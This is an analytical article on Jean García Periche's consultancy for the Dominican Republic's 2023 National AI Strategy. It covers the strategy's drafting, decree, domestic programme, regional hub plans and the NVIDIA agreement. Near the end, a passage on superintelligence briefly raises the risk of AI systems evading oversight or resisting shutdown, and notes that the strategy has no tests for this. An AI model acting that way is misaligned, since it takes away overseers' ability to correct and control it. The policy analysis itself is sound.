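# Jean García Periche on national AI strategies in Latin America and the Dominican Republic

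## García Periche's role in writing the Dominican AI strategy

Jean García Periche is co-founder and president of GENIA Latinoamérica, a regional platform for research and development in artificial intelligence (AI). García Periche was a consultant on the Dominican Republic's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, or ENIA), which the government launched in October 2023. García Periche has called for Latin American countries to build AI jointly instead of importing it, and for a regional treaty against autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ENIA also contains plans for regional cooperation on AI, but many people worked on the strategy, and there is little public record of what García Periche contributed.

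A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out its goals for AI over a period of years, the measures it intends to take and the offices that will carry them out. It can give ministries common priorities, and a president can order executive offices to follow it. Unlike a law, it does not on its own create offences, place duties on companies or release money that the legislature has not approved, and a later government can drop it. How far a strategy binds anyone depends on the legal act that adopts it, which in the Dominican case was a presidential decree.

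### Career and affiliations

Much of the public information about García Periche's career is self-reported, in a first-person profile on the University of Oxford website. García Periche describes GENIA there as a platform "incubated at NASA Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley" and mentions founding E-Quality, a training centre for digital skills. García Periche also reports being a member of the AI Connect programme, an ambassador for the European Union's AI4Gov network, a member of two international AI bodies and, earlier, an AI policy affiliate at The Future Society. The profile lists research interests in the use of AI in global governance, regional integration in Latin America, and the epistemology of transhumanism and virtual minds.

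The profile omits García Periche's best-documented affiliation outside GENIA, the Responsible AI Fellowship. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, set up the fellowship with Microsoft to study how AI helps and harms developing countries. The center pays fellows a stipend and refers readers to a Microsoft series for their views. Microsoft (2024) published an essay by García Periche in that series, with a short biography, and counted the Dominican Republic among the fourteen countries the fellows came from. The fellowship began in 2023, the year the government drafted the ENIA.

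The evidence for García Periche's involvement with AI Connect and The Future Society is the Oxford profile. The Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Center* page describes AI Connect as a $1.3 million agreement under which the US State Department funded the council to encourage responsible AI policies worldwide. According to the Stimson Center, the programme aimed to build a community of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups around the recommendations on trustworthy AI of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The membership listed in the profile therefore indicates participation in a programme funded by the State Department, not a post at the department. The Future Society's *Press Room* page describes the organisation as an independent nonprofit with a mission "to align AI through better governance".

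A statement by GENIA is not necessarily a statement by García Periche, because the organisation has its own legal form and management. GENIA Latinoamérica's *Response to Request for Information*, a letter to the US standards agency NIST, gives the organisation's name as "GENIA Latinoamerica, P.B.C." The initials stand for public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that commits itself to a stated public purpose. Felipe Castro Quiles signed the letter as chief executive.

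### How the government drafted the strategy

The order to write an AI strategy came from the National Innovation Policy 2030, which President Luis Abinader approved in May 2022 (Presidencia de la República Dominicana, 2023) and the government launched the following month. OGTIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (ENIA) places the mandate in the policy's strand on effective governance. OGTIC, the government office for information and communication technologies, coordinated the work with the Innovation Cabinet, an interministerial body. Bartolomé Pujals headed both OGTIC and the cabinet's executive office. The government therefore decided to have an AI strategy more than a year before the strategy's launch.

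OGTIC then drew on two outside consultancies. The Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF) advised on the drafting method, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI, or BCIE in Spanish) supported the hiring of an expert consultant in AI policy. OGTIC's account of the consultancies does not name the expert, but the credits page of the same document lists only García Periche as a CABEI consultant. The account also gives no fee, contract dates or terms of reference. At the launch, CABEI's country director, Hostos Rizik, said the bank had approved the funds because it recognised the importance of AI for development, according to the Dominican news site En Segundos.

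Working sessions followed from 5 to 7 June 2023. Diario Digital reported that participants would split into groups on ethics, human talent, data and infrastructure, and research and innovation, with a further high-level group. The organisers expected the sessions to define the strategy's pillars and objectives and to produce investment proposals. If the sessions worked as planned, the strategy's main structure was developed collectively. The participants included ministries, the central bank, two universities, the national business council, the telecoms companies Claro and Altice, and technology firms such as Google, Microsoft and Huawei. Diario Digital's list does not include GENIA, but the newspaper did not present the list as complete.

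The government also opened a public consultation. OGTIC gives no dates for it and says only that "hundreds of people" took part in the consultation and the working groups combined. It says they contributed detailed analyses and proposals on ethics, infrastructure, education, research, funding and governance. OGTIC, which organised the process, describes the result as a consensus on the strategy's objectives, actions and policies. An outsider cannot tell which measures came from the public, officials or the consultant without comparing the submissions with the final text.

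The high-level group had a more political purpose. Led by the Ministry of the Presidency, it brought together the leaders of state institutions to secure their commitment to carrying out the strategy, and its members also suggested changes to the content. OGTIC says the group had twenty member institutions but lists nineteen, including ten ministries and government offices, both chambers of Congress, the Supreme Court and the central bank. The Ministry of Defence, which took part in the June sessions, is not on the list.

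The strategy's structure was in place by September 2023, when Abinader presented it in Cuba at a summit of the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Noticentro reported that he described three pillars (smart government, a hub for talent and innovation, and a data hub) and a fourth, regional pillar that cuts across them. The ENIA that the government launched at the presidential palace in October has the same four pillars.

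### What Decree 498-23 makes binding

Abinader signed Decree 498-23 on 11 October 2023, approving the ENIA and its action plan and keeping the strategy in force until 31 December 2030. The decree's firm obligations fall on the executive branch, where every body must coordinate its AI projects with the Innovation Cabinet and seek to align them with the strategy. Each body must also include those projects in its multi-year, strategic and operational plans, following the economy ministry's guidelines. The Innovation Cabinet must develop a method for tracking progress, and its executive office must help the other bodies design, run and evaluate their projects.

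The decree is weaker on funding. Abinader instructed the budget office to take the steps needed to secure funds for the action plan's priority projects in each relevant year's draft budget law. The decree specifies no amount, and Congress still has the final vote on the budget. The decree only invites the other branches of the state to add their own initiatives, so having seats in the high-level group did not oblige the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies or the Supreme Court to act.

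The decree from the Presidencia de la República Dominicana contains no penalties and no duties for private companies. Its articles mention neither García Periche nor GENIA. They also allow the cabinet to revise the strategy's objectives, lines of action and targets every year, so the policy set out in October 2023 could change before 2030.

### What the credits page allows one to attribute

The credits page is the main evidence for García Periche's part in the text. It credits officials of OGTIC, the Ministry of the Presidency and the Innovation Cabinet with technical coordination, technical review and editing. Under the final heading, "Contenido técnico" (technical content) and "Acompañamiento técnico" (technical support), it lists García Periche first, as a CABEI consultant and president of GENIA Latinoamérica. Eleven more names follow, including Pujals and OGTIC's director of innovation,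 Melissa Muñoz Suro, and then the Innovation Cabinet's team as a whole.

García Periche's name comes first in the block, which fits both the label of technical content and the job for which OGTIC says it needed an expert. However, the order of the names does not show where the list for content ends and the list for support begins. He may share the credit for content with all eleven, or some of them may belong under support. In either case, he contributed to a document that officials coordinated and reviewed.

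A July 2026 copy of OGTIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (2026) shows that OGTIC has since changed the page. Itracked removed a line that gave García Periche's CABEI title twice and added four names after the original eleven. García Periche is still listed first in the block, with both titles. The additions suggest that OGTIC uses the page to acknowledge everyone who took part, which makes it a poor guide to who wrote a particular chapter.

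Other accounts attribute the ENIA to institutions. The International Science Council (2025) credits its development to OGTIC in collaboration with the Innovation Cabinet, and the OECD's policy database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA)* (2026), puts the same two bodies in charge of it. In an e-book about the strategy, OGTIC (2024) acknowledges the backing of experts from institutions such as CAF and CABEI. García Periche's Oxford profile and Microsoft essay do not mention the consultancy, and there is no known interview or column in which García Periche describes the drafting.

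One could try to fill the gap by comparing García Periche's writing with the ENIA, and the two are similar in places. In the essay of January 2024, he calls AI the "biggest commercial opportunity in the world economy", in quotation marks. Joel Santos, then minister of the presidency, used nearly the same words in Spanish in his foreword to the ENIA, taking them from a study by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. García Periche also writes that Latin Americans must become developers of AI rather than just consumers. The ENIA has a chapter on technological sovereignty, a country's ability to develop and control technology without relying heavily on foreign states or companies. The strategy's introduction also has a passage on superintelligence, which might remind a reader of the interest in virtual minds that García Periche states in the Oxford profile.

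None of this identifies an author. The slogan has a common source that anyone could quote, and technological sovereignty is a widespread theme in the politics of developing countries. The essay appeared three months after the launch, so García Periche may have carried language into it from the joint document. The record supports only that García Periche was the AI policy expert attached to the project through CABEI and probably supplied technical content. It does not support attributing any given measure in the ENIA to García Periche, or reading the strategy as a statement of García Periche's views.

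### Consultant and project partner

García Periche, who had worked on the strategy as a consultant, was also connected with it as president of GENIA. At the launch, Abinader announced that the Ministry of the Presidency, OGTIC and GENIA had signed a memorandum of understanding to create Latam 4.0, a project to build a regional AI industry. Diario Digital's *República Dominicana ya cuenta con la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) names the same three partners. En Segundos reported that the coalition was to set up the talent hub and the data hub, two of the ENIA's three main pillars. In his foreword to the strategy, Abinader presents Latam 4.0 as the means of leading the way to a regional AI ecosystem.

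The government published both facts. The credits page gives García Periche's two titles together, Abinader publicly announced the memorandum, and García Periche spoke at the launch as president of GENIA. In the Microsoft essay, he writes of GENIA's "partnership with the Presidency of the Dominican Republic", whose purpose was to extend Latam 4.0 across Latin America. None of the government, CABEI or García Periche is known to have explained publicly how the two roles related to each other, including whether the consultancy had ended before talks on the memorandum began, or whether other organisations could have applied to be the partner. The lack of an explanation is not evidence of impropriety, but it leaves open whether Latam 4.0 entered the strategy through the consultant's drafting, through GENIA's dealings with the presidency, or at the government's own request.

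The launch also included a demonstration of Taina, a pilot assistant from GENIA meant to help citizens renew an identity card, apply for a permit or report a traffic accident by voice or text, according to DR1's *Breaking the ice for artificial intelligence to go mainstream here* (2023). OECD's *Taina (Public Service Agent)* (2026), a database entry from August, describes an assistant with the same name and a similar purpose, developed by OGTIC with the Universidad del Caribe. It is unclear whether that assistant grew out of GENIA's pilot.

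## The programme for government, education and industry

The ENIA's domestic programme, to which García Periche contributed as a consultant, covers public administration, training and industry. OGTIC justifies it with a World Bank study of why Dominican growth may not last. The economy grew much faster than the Latin American average for two decades, but the bank found that it did so by accumulation (broadly, adding workers, buildings and machines), while productivity rose slowly. The bank links this pattern to disparities and stagnant wages, and names inadequate human capital as an obstacle to productivity.

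Growth has stayed strong since then. Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *Discurso Presidente Rendición de Cuentas ante la Asamblea Nacional* (2025), the text of Abinader's annual address to Congress, puts it at 5% in 2024, twice the regional average. This is consistent with the bank's argument, because an economy can grow by accumulation for years before that kind of growth reaches its limits.

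OGTIC proposes innovation, and AI in particular, as the remedy. The benefits it cites are estimates for the world, the United States or Latin America as a whole, so they are weak evidence of what AI would do for Dominican firms.

To guide the investment, OGTIC draws on mission-oriented policy, an approach promoted by the economist Mariana Mazzucato in which the state directs public money and effort at a stated social problem. Under the ENIA, a coalition of companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups would design research projects around such problems. The state would help fund the projects, and firms would sell the resulting products at home and abroad. The ministries of industry and economy would run this industrial policy from 2024 to 2030.

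OGTIC describes missions as specific objectives, but its examples are broad: better agriculture, public safety, energy efficiency, financial inclusion, innovation in health and sustainable transport. None has a numerical target or a deadline. If the mission were to cut crop losses by a given share within five years, a funder would know which projects to reject, whereas almost any farming project could qualify as "better agriculture".

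### Governance of AI, with AI and by AI

OGTIC divides its public-sector plans into governance of AI, with AI and by AI. Governance of AI means the rules and institutions that keep its use responsible, such as an ethics code. In governance with AI, the technology supports officials. For example, the planned anti-corruption system would search procurement and budget data for suspicious patterns and alert staff to possible fraud.

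Governance by AI goes further by automating administrative work, including through autonomous systems that make decisions from large volumes of data. A modest example is a chatbot that answers a citizen's question without an official. This category is the riskiest of the three and the least specific, since OGTIC does not name any decision, such as granting a permit or a benefit, that an autonomous system should make.

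If an official decides with the help of AI, a citizen can hold that official to account, but a citizen facing an automated decision needs to know that a machine made it and how to appeal. In *Estado del Ecosistema de IA en República Dominicana*, José A. Guridi found that the constitution guarantees due process, but that no law required anyone to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and no law or policy provided for supervision or compensation when AI caused harm. Guridi wrote the report as a consultant to UNESCO, using its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire on how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically.

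### New rules and offices

Under the ENIA, a new General Directorate of Innovation and Digital Development would coordinate and monitor the strategy and oversee the proper use of AI in the country. The National Innovation Policy 2030 had already called for the directorate, and the government included it in a draft law on innovation.

The case for revising Law 172-13, on personal data, is the clearest. Guridi found that the law lets people correct and delete their data but does not require organisations to be transparent about how they use data or to collect only what they need. It also does not set up a specialised data protection authority. OGTIC proposes to add all three, along with clear rules on notice and consent, stronger protection for health data and better enforcement. Its proposal does not mention impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's privacy risks before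 using it, although Guridi had identified their absence as another gap.

The ENIA provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which firms test new products while the regulator learns what rules they need. A permanent committee of public institutions would oversee the sandboxes. Subcommittees for fields such as banking, insurance, health and education would bring in companies, academics and civil society groups. A firm could try out a service in real time, and the committee would measure its effects and consider whether the rules should change. OGTIC does not specify which existing rules a firm could set aside during a test, or who would compensate a customer harmed by the test.

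The ethics code would adapt UNESCO's recommendations to Dominican conditions. The government would have to tell citizens when AI systems used their data to profile them or make decisions about them in public services. The code would also set up ways to claim compensation and allow regulators and courts to ask how a system works internally. A code probably could not give courts such powers or bind private companies without supporting legislation. Guridi raised a similar concern and recommended control mechanisms so that the code would be more than a declaration.

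Public procurement offers a quicker route because the state can set conditions for its own purchases. Agencies would need special approval before buying an AI system and would choose from a list of certified vendors. Certification would cover technical and ethical standards, including security and privacy, and would also apply to the intermediaries and processes through which the state acquires a system. When Guridi made his assessment, the country had no AI-specific procurement rules. He advised the government to prioritise them because they can spread good practice faster than strict regulation.

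Each public institution would also get a data department that reports directly to its minister or director. The department's data scientists would build dashboards and look for trends that could inform decisions. Staffing these departments could be difficult. Guridi counted only eleven higher-education programmes in AI, machine learning or data science in the country, and seven of them were short diploma courses.

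### Training and incentives for business

The talent hub, #YoSoyFuturoRD, is meant to ease that shortage. It would certify 10,000 students and professionals in basic AI skills. The state university, the Universidad Autónoma de Santo Domingo (UASD), would open a bachelor's degree in data science and a master's in AI. Schools would teach AI in modules suited to each age group, and the hub would help train their teachers. This would be a large change, since Guridi found neither AI nor basic programming in the school curriculum.

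The hub would offer workers courses ranging from an introduction to AI to the use of particular tools. Employers could claim tax reductions or credits for spending on AI training, and the government would check those claims through electronic invoices to prevent tax evasion. A separate law would offer tax incentives for research and development (R&D).

OGTIC argues that tax cuts alone will not create an AI industry and that the state must invest and take risks itself. The planned Innovation Support Fund would therefore provide seed capital and pay for research. However, the plan gives the hub conflicting roles. It would help ensure that the state awarded research money competitively, while also designing and running projects. Its experts would then join OGTIC in evaluating the strategy's results, so the hub would in effect be judging some of its own work. The coalition that was to set up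 the hub included García Periche's company, GENIA.

### Deadlines, money and indicators

OGTIC says that the action plan contains 50 initiatives, although the numbered entries add up to 55. Most have a lead body and a date, including these:

| Measure | Lead body | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation directorate | Ministry of the Presidency | 2024 |
| Data departments | Ministry of Public Administration | 2024 |
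| Revision of Law 172-13 | Government ethics directorate | 2025 |
| Sandbox committee | Ministry of the Presidency | 2025 |
| AI rules for procurement | Public procurement directorate | 2025 |
| Two degrees at the state university | UASD | 2025 |
| Centre of excellence for AI in government | Ministry of Public Administration | 2026 |
| Incentives law for industry | Ministry of Finance | 2027 |
| Certification for 10,000 people | #YoSoyFuturoRD | 2023–2030 |

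OGTIC's plan names sources of finance (the Innovation Support Fund, loans from multilateral banks and private investment) but gives no budget for any measure. Guridi had pointed out that the draft lacked budget allocations. A later chapter of the same assessment presents the fund as the solution, but naming the fund does not guarantee that it will have money. In *ENIA*, a 2025 chapter, Abel López, the strategy's coordinator at OGTIC, still described the fund's work in the future tense.

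The main financial target comes from the National Innovation Policy, which aims to raise R&D spending to 1% of GDP by 2030. Guridi, using a government source, put spending at 0.086% of GDP, while López puts it below 0.03%. To reach the target, that share would have to grow about twelvefold by Guridi's figure and more than thirtyfold by López's. Because the two estimates differ so much, the government would struggle to show how much progress it had made.

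OGTIC also set targets for 2025, 2027 and 2030. The share of ministries, directorates and other state bodies that have adopted AI should reach 25%, then 50%, then 70%, and the number of public AI training programmes should reach 10, then 20, then 30. The tables give no starting values, and OGTIC itself is the source for most of the AI indicators. One of the other indicators relies on the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which the bank discontinued in 2021, two years before the ENIA's launch. Guridi advised the government to seek international help with the indicators because AI adoption indices had proved hard to design and measure.

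### The virtual assistant, from target to result

These indicators can show little about a single measure, such as the planned virtual assistant. The assistant is meant to use generative AI to answer citizens' questions about government procedures and help them solve common problems. The action plan makes OGTIC responsible for building AI into the state's existing customer service channels between 2023 and 2028.

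After GENIA's pilot of Taina, OGTIC planned a project, CiudadanIA, to collect examples of Dominican Spanish through "smart windows" in busy parts of the capital, starting in mid-2024. To show why these were needed, the assessment gives the example of a Dominican who asks for a "papel de buena conducta" (good conduct paper), meaning a certificate showing no criminal record. A model trained on other varieties of Spanish might not recognise the phrase. In 2025 López described Taina as still under development. By August 2026 the OECD's policy database listed an OGTIC assistant called Taina.

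The government had therefore gone well beyond writing a strategy. But without ratings from citizens, the existence of an AI assistant is weak evidence of better public services. The closest indicator, the share of state bodies that have adopted AI, would not measure how well their assistants answer. A separate measure in the ENIA would fill this gap by setting criteria for technical quality and transparency and having citizens rate AI services with stars. The Ministry of Public Administration was due to introduce it in 2025.

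### What the government carried out

Training progressed fastest. The Universidad del Caribe developed a master's in applied AI with Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey, and OGTIC and the higher education ministry helped to launch it in March 2024. The state university's own master's was scheduled for a year later. López lists it among the ENIA's programmes but does not say whether it had opened. OGTIC also started an academy for its staff in February 2024.

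López also reports the launch of INCUBO, a programme that trains university students in AI, and INTRO, which teaches science and technology to young people. Their combined target of 10,000 new developers a year is far more ambitious than the ENIA's target of 10,000 certificates over the period to 2030. López does not say how many people had graduated from either programme.

There is less evidence of legal change. Neither López nor the assessment's follow-up chapter, which covers events up to early 2024, reports that the government had created the directorate or the sandbox committee, revised Law 172-13 or adopted the ethics code. Both accounts predate the end of 2025, when most of these measures were due, so they do not show what the government had completed by late 2026. Congress had begun to discuss AI. According to SenadoRD's *Panel de Inteligencia Artificial*, Senator Franklyn Rodríguez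 Garabitos had submitted guidelines for an AI law, and an adviser to the Senate called the ENIA an indispensable reference for drafting it.

The government has pointed to the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI as a sign of success. The index, compiled by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, measures what countries have in place to promote responsible AI. The Dominican Republic scored 23.18 out of 100 and came 50th of 138 countries, Diario Digital reported. It ranked first among nine Caribbean countries and sixth in Latin America, just behind Colombia and ahead of Argentina.

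Diario Digital credited the ranking to the ENIA, but the dates make this doubtful. The researchers asked about conditions between November 2021 and November 2023, and Abinader approved the strategy only in October 2023. The document may have earned some points, but the government had almost no time to carry out the strategy. The score is also low in absolute terms, so the ranking reflects the weakness of other countries' policies as much as Dominican progress.

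Said Saillant, a Dominican AI expert, described a more basic obstacle in a July 2024 interview with En Segundos. He said many people lacked digital skills as simple as using a computer properly, and he called for training in how to recognise reliable information. Guridi's figures on access support the concern. Of the households surveyed, 49.2% of urban ones had internet, compared with 30.6% of rural ones, and he found no measure in the draft ENIA to close that infrastructure gap. OGTIC recognised the skills problem in its indicators, which include a target for 60% of low-income residents to have basic or intermediate digital skills by 2030, but its education objectives concentrate on AI.

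The government has spent heavily on access outside the ENIA's action plan. In the February 2025 address, Abinader said the government had connected 4,500 schools to broadband, reaching 70% of students, and had given students more than 57,000 tablets and small laptops in 2024. These figures, from the Presidencia de la República Dominicana, do not measure whether pupils learned to use the technology, which was Saillant's point.

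Saillant also said that parts of the ENIA were already out of date and recommended that a council of experts in economics, ethics and technology review it every one to three months. The decree allows revisions once a year, and OGTIC planned to check progress every quarter. His case for independent experts is strong because the hub helps evaluate its own work. Monthly changes to the strategy would be harder to justify, because ministries budget annually and a new law can take more than a year.

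### Superintelligence in the introduction

The ENIA's introduction also discusses superintelligence, which OGTIC describes as AI that surpasses humans in all cognitive activities. It cites "a study by the University of Oxford" for the claim that 50% of AI experts expect superintelligence by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The reference list does not include the original survey, but the dates match those in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled researchers in 2012 and 2013.

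OGTIC misreports that survey in two ways. First, Müller and Bostrom asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, not superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of that. Second, the percentages were probabilities, not shares of experts. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

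According to the introduction, a growing number of experts thought strong AI could emerge by the end of the 2020s. This view has held up better than the survey. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

OGTIC then mentions the 2023 open letter that called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. It concludes from the letter that countries need to cooperate on ethical standards, and turns to algorithmic bias and social inclusion. These are real problems, but many supporters of a pause were worried about a different one, that people might lose control of highly capable AI.

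None of the ENIA's objectives addresses loss of control. The ethics code would provide supervision and redress for harm in general, and Objective 1.2.5 would ban autonomous weapons, but no measure calls for testing whether an advanced system evades oversight or resists shutdown. López mentions superintelligence only as a reason for Latin American countries to invest in research together. A small country that does not build the most advanced models has limited influence over how companies train them, but it can decide which ones its government buys. The planned certification of vendors would be an obvious place to require such tests.

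## The plan for a regional AI hub, compared with other countries' strategies

According to En Segundos, García Periche said at the launch of the ENIA in October 2023 that the Dominican Republic should see itself as a key regional player, because AI had become a geopolitical issue that would help define the rules of the world order in this century. Diario Digital reported a shorter version of the remarks, and neither outlet quoted him directly. He is not known to have developed the point in a column or interview. His University of Oxford profile lists regional integration as a research interest but does not describe what form it should take.

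These remarks concern who will have the power to set the rules for AI. In the ENIA, OGTIC argues instead from scale. It claims that the country can expand its AI industry and protect human rights only through a regional approach, but it does not lay out its reasoning step by step. The implied argument is that an AI industry needs customers, data and computing power, and that one small country has too little of each, so it should build the industry with its neighbours. OGTIC adds that the Dominican Republic should lead the effort.

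### Testing the argument from scale

The regional market is larger. At the launch, María Isabel Mejía of CAF said that Latin America's combined economy exceeded $5 trillion and that its AI market would generate $500 billion by 2030. The International Science Council attributes the same $500 billion to a 2017 estimate by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), but describes it as AI's contribution to the region's GDP. That contribution can include what a bank gains by using software from California, so most of the money may never reach Latin American developers. PwC also put the contribution at 5.4% of GDP, which implies an economy of more than $9 trillion, far above Mejía's figure unless the two use different measures.

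A small country can also sell outside its region. The International Science Council points to growing demand for software developers, particularly in the United States. Uruguay, with about a third of the Dominican Republic's population, is among the three leading countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA). A common language and similar public services make it cheaper to adapt a product for a neighbouring country. This is a good reason to seek regional customers, but it does not show that an AI industry needs them.

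Whether countries should pool data depends on the kind of data. OGTIC proposes regional repositories for public health, the environment and migration. Disease outbreaks and storms cross borders, so records from several countries can reveal patterns that one country would miss. Pooling is less useful for language, because Chilean or Mexican recordings would not train an assistant on the Dominican expressions that OGTIC planned to collect for Taina. Migration data carries the greatest risk, since OGTIC wants to use it for more efficient migration control, and a mistake in a shared database could affect a person in more than one country.

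The case for a regional hub is strongest on computing power. Advanced processors are expensive even when idle, so countries that share them can each pay less. However, how much computing power a country needs depends on whether it trains a large model from scratch or adapts an existing one. La Nación's opinion piece *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025) points to low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a way to tailor existing models to the region for a fraction of the computing cost.

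LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Suppose one layer of a model is a table, W, of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The developer uses W + BA in its place, where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. This reduces computing by a smaller proportion, because the machine must still run the whole model during training. Even so, a ministry that wants an assistant to understand local Spanish may not need a supercomputer.

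The argument is weakest in its last step, from regional scale to Dominican leadership. Countries that share computing power still have to decide where to put the machines, and the reasonable criteria are electricity, network connections, skilled staff and price. OGTIC does not compare the Dominican Republic with other possible hosts on any of these.

### The Data Hub

The Data Hub is the ENIA's plan for addressing the shortage of computing power. OGTIC describes it as a network of computing centres with supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Researchers and private partners would be able to use the machines, and the hub would sell storage and processing to the rest of the region.

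The hub would also include a public "data lake" holding large amounts of information in its original form, with common rules on who could use it and how long the hub kept it. A knowledge graph, which records how items of data relate to one another, would help different systems interpret the data consistently. The design is federated, so institutions could connect their data without moving all of it to one place.

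OGTIC was to build the hub between 2023 and 2025, and the government was to seek a loan from multilateral banks to buy the equipment. The plan doesn't specify the amount of computing power or the price of the services, and it names no foreign customer. OGTIC says only that it would assess the capacity of the country and the region. That assessment should have come before the promise to become a regional supplier, because Dominican taxpayers would have to repay the loan if the machines had no customers. There is no known report that the hub was selling services abroad by late 2026.

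The hub is also in tension with the ENIA's second objective, technological and data sovereignty. Under that objective, OGTIC wants to store and process data inside the country to reduce dependence on foreign servers. In the chapter on the hub, however, it counts storage anywhere in the region as a gain in sovereignty. But a server in Santo Domingo is still foreign to a ministry in Guatemala. If neighbouring governments adopted the Dominican policy, they would keep their sensitive data at home, and the hub would lose some of its most likely customers. The hub would have a better chance of attracting less sensitive work, such as climate simulations.

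### Latam 4.0 and the other regional commitments

Latam 4.0 was meant to supply partners for the regional hub. OGTIC describes it as a coalition of governments, companies, universities and civil society groups that would run joint science projects and carry out a regional AI strategy. The Innovation Cabinet was to lead it from 2023 to 2030, with the foreign ministry involved.

The project aimed to conduct joint research on common problems and to promote "Industry 4.0" exports (goods and services based on AI and automation) throughout Latin America. These aims could conflict, because a neighbouring government might gladly share the costs and results of research but has less reason to help a Dominican competitor find customers.

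The ENIA's "Escala Regional" (regional scale) chapter contains several related commitments:

| Commitment | Lead body | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a foreign policy that promotes AI | Foreign ministry | 2023 |
| Latin American Council for Innovation and Knowledge | Foreign ministry | 2024 |
| Participation in the regional AI ethics council | OGTIC | 2023–2025 |
| Agreement in the Americas on democratic values in AI | OGTIC | 2023–2025 |
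| Regional data repository | OGTIC | 2024–2030 |
| Common standards for exchanging data across borders | OGTIC | 2025–2027 |

The Latin American council is the most ambitious of these. OGTIC calls it the first international agency for AI research and development in Latin America. Other governments would have to agree to join and pay for it, so allowing a year to create it was unrealistic.

OGTIC also leaves the boundaries of the region unclear. The council would serve all of Latin America, while a planned ethics code would cover the members of the Central American Integration System (SICA). OGTIC wanted to pursue the agreement on democratic values with allies such as the Alliance for Development in Democracy, a group that includes Costa Rica and Panama. Limiting the region to democracies might make it easier to agree on rights, but it would shrink the market and the pool of data that the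 argument from scale relies on.

GENIA Latinoamérica, the government's partner in Latam 4.0, includes the United States in its idea of the region. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, it called for a regional AI strategy in the Americas and argued that partners in the hemisphere could "position US influence at the forefront of AI innovation". The letter shows that GENIA saw regional integration partly as a way to extend US influence, whereas the ENIA aims to reduce dependence on foreign countries. The letter does not establish García Periche's own position.

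The public record of Latam 4.0 consists mainly of reports from the launch and García Periche's essay of January 2024. There is no known budget, joint project, regional strategy or list of member countries. The project may have continued without publicity, but a coalition of governments and companies would normally have left more public evidence after three years.

The government had more success in existing forums. In October 2024, twenty countries unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the third ministerial summit on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024). UNESCO and CAF supported the choice. Hosting a summit gives a country some influence over the agenda and costs far less than creating a new international agency.

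### The NVIDIA agreement

For computing and training, the government turned to NVIDIA, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips. The Administrative Ministry of the Presidency signed a memorandum of understanding with NVIDIA on 14 October 2025, according to Dominican Today's *Government and NVIDIA sign memorandum to promote AI training, innovation, and research* (2025). Abinader later told Congress that the agreement would develop skills, train staff and create a Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence. In the text from the Senado de la República Dominicana, this statement appears in a passage on foreign investment and economic diversification.

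Dataconomy's *Nvidia to build AI center of excellence in Dominican Republic* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute would help train more than 1,000 Dominican professionals by 2026, and that the agreement also provides for a National AI Factory. NVIDIA uses the term "AI factory" for a data centre built to train and run AI models, so the factory is the part of the agreement closest to the ENIA's Data Hub.

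The list of priorities varies by source. Dominican Today names health, education, transport, public safety, finance and tourism. The Dominican Republic's statement at the United Nations left out finance and tourism and added agriculture. Both lists are as broad as the ENIA's missions.

No known public source gives the amount NVIDIA or the government will pay, or the number of processors the factory will have. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and leaves firm obligations to later contracts. Without those contracts, an outsider cannot tell whether NVIDIA is investing in the country, donating courses or mainly gaining a customer.

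José Ignacio Paliza, the minister of the presidency, started construction of the centre on 22 June 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Gobierno deja iniciada la construcción del Centro de Excelencia en Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The site is the Santo Domingo Cyberpark, a technology park. The Instituto Tecnológico de las Américas, a public technical college, will run specialised training, international certifications and applied research, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *ITLA asume liderazgo académico del primer Centro de Excelencia en Inteligencia Artificial*. The presidency's announcement lists two government offices, NVIDIA and the park as the other partners, and does not mention GENIA or any other Latin American government.

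In September, Abinader said that the centre should be ready by the end of the year, according to El Día's *Abinader adelanta acuerdo con Nvidia y centro de excelencia en inteligencia artificial* (2026). As of early December, there was no known report that it had opened, or of how many of the 1,000 professionals had completed their training.

### Does the agreement increase technological sovereignty?

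Officials present the agreement as a step towards digital sovereignty, and DR1's *Presidency announces landmark AI partnership with NVIDIA, launching regional center of excellence* (2025) repeats the phrase. At the signing, Abinader said the centre would show that the country "doesn't just consume technology but creates it". García Periche's essay has a similar line, but he is not known to have commented publicly on the agreement.

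The case in favour starts from the ENIA's definition of technological sovereignty, which rules out only excessive dependence on foreign countries and companies and does not require the country to make everything itself. No Latin American country makes advanced AI chips. Dominican engineers who learn to build and adapt models keep those skills even if the agreement ends. Public bodies could also use machines in the country to process medical or tax records without sending them abroad.

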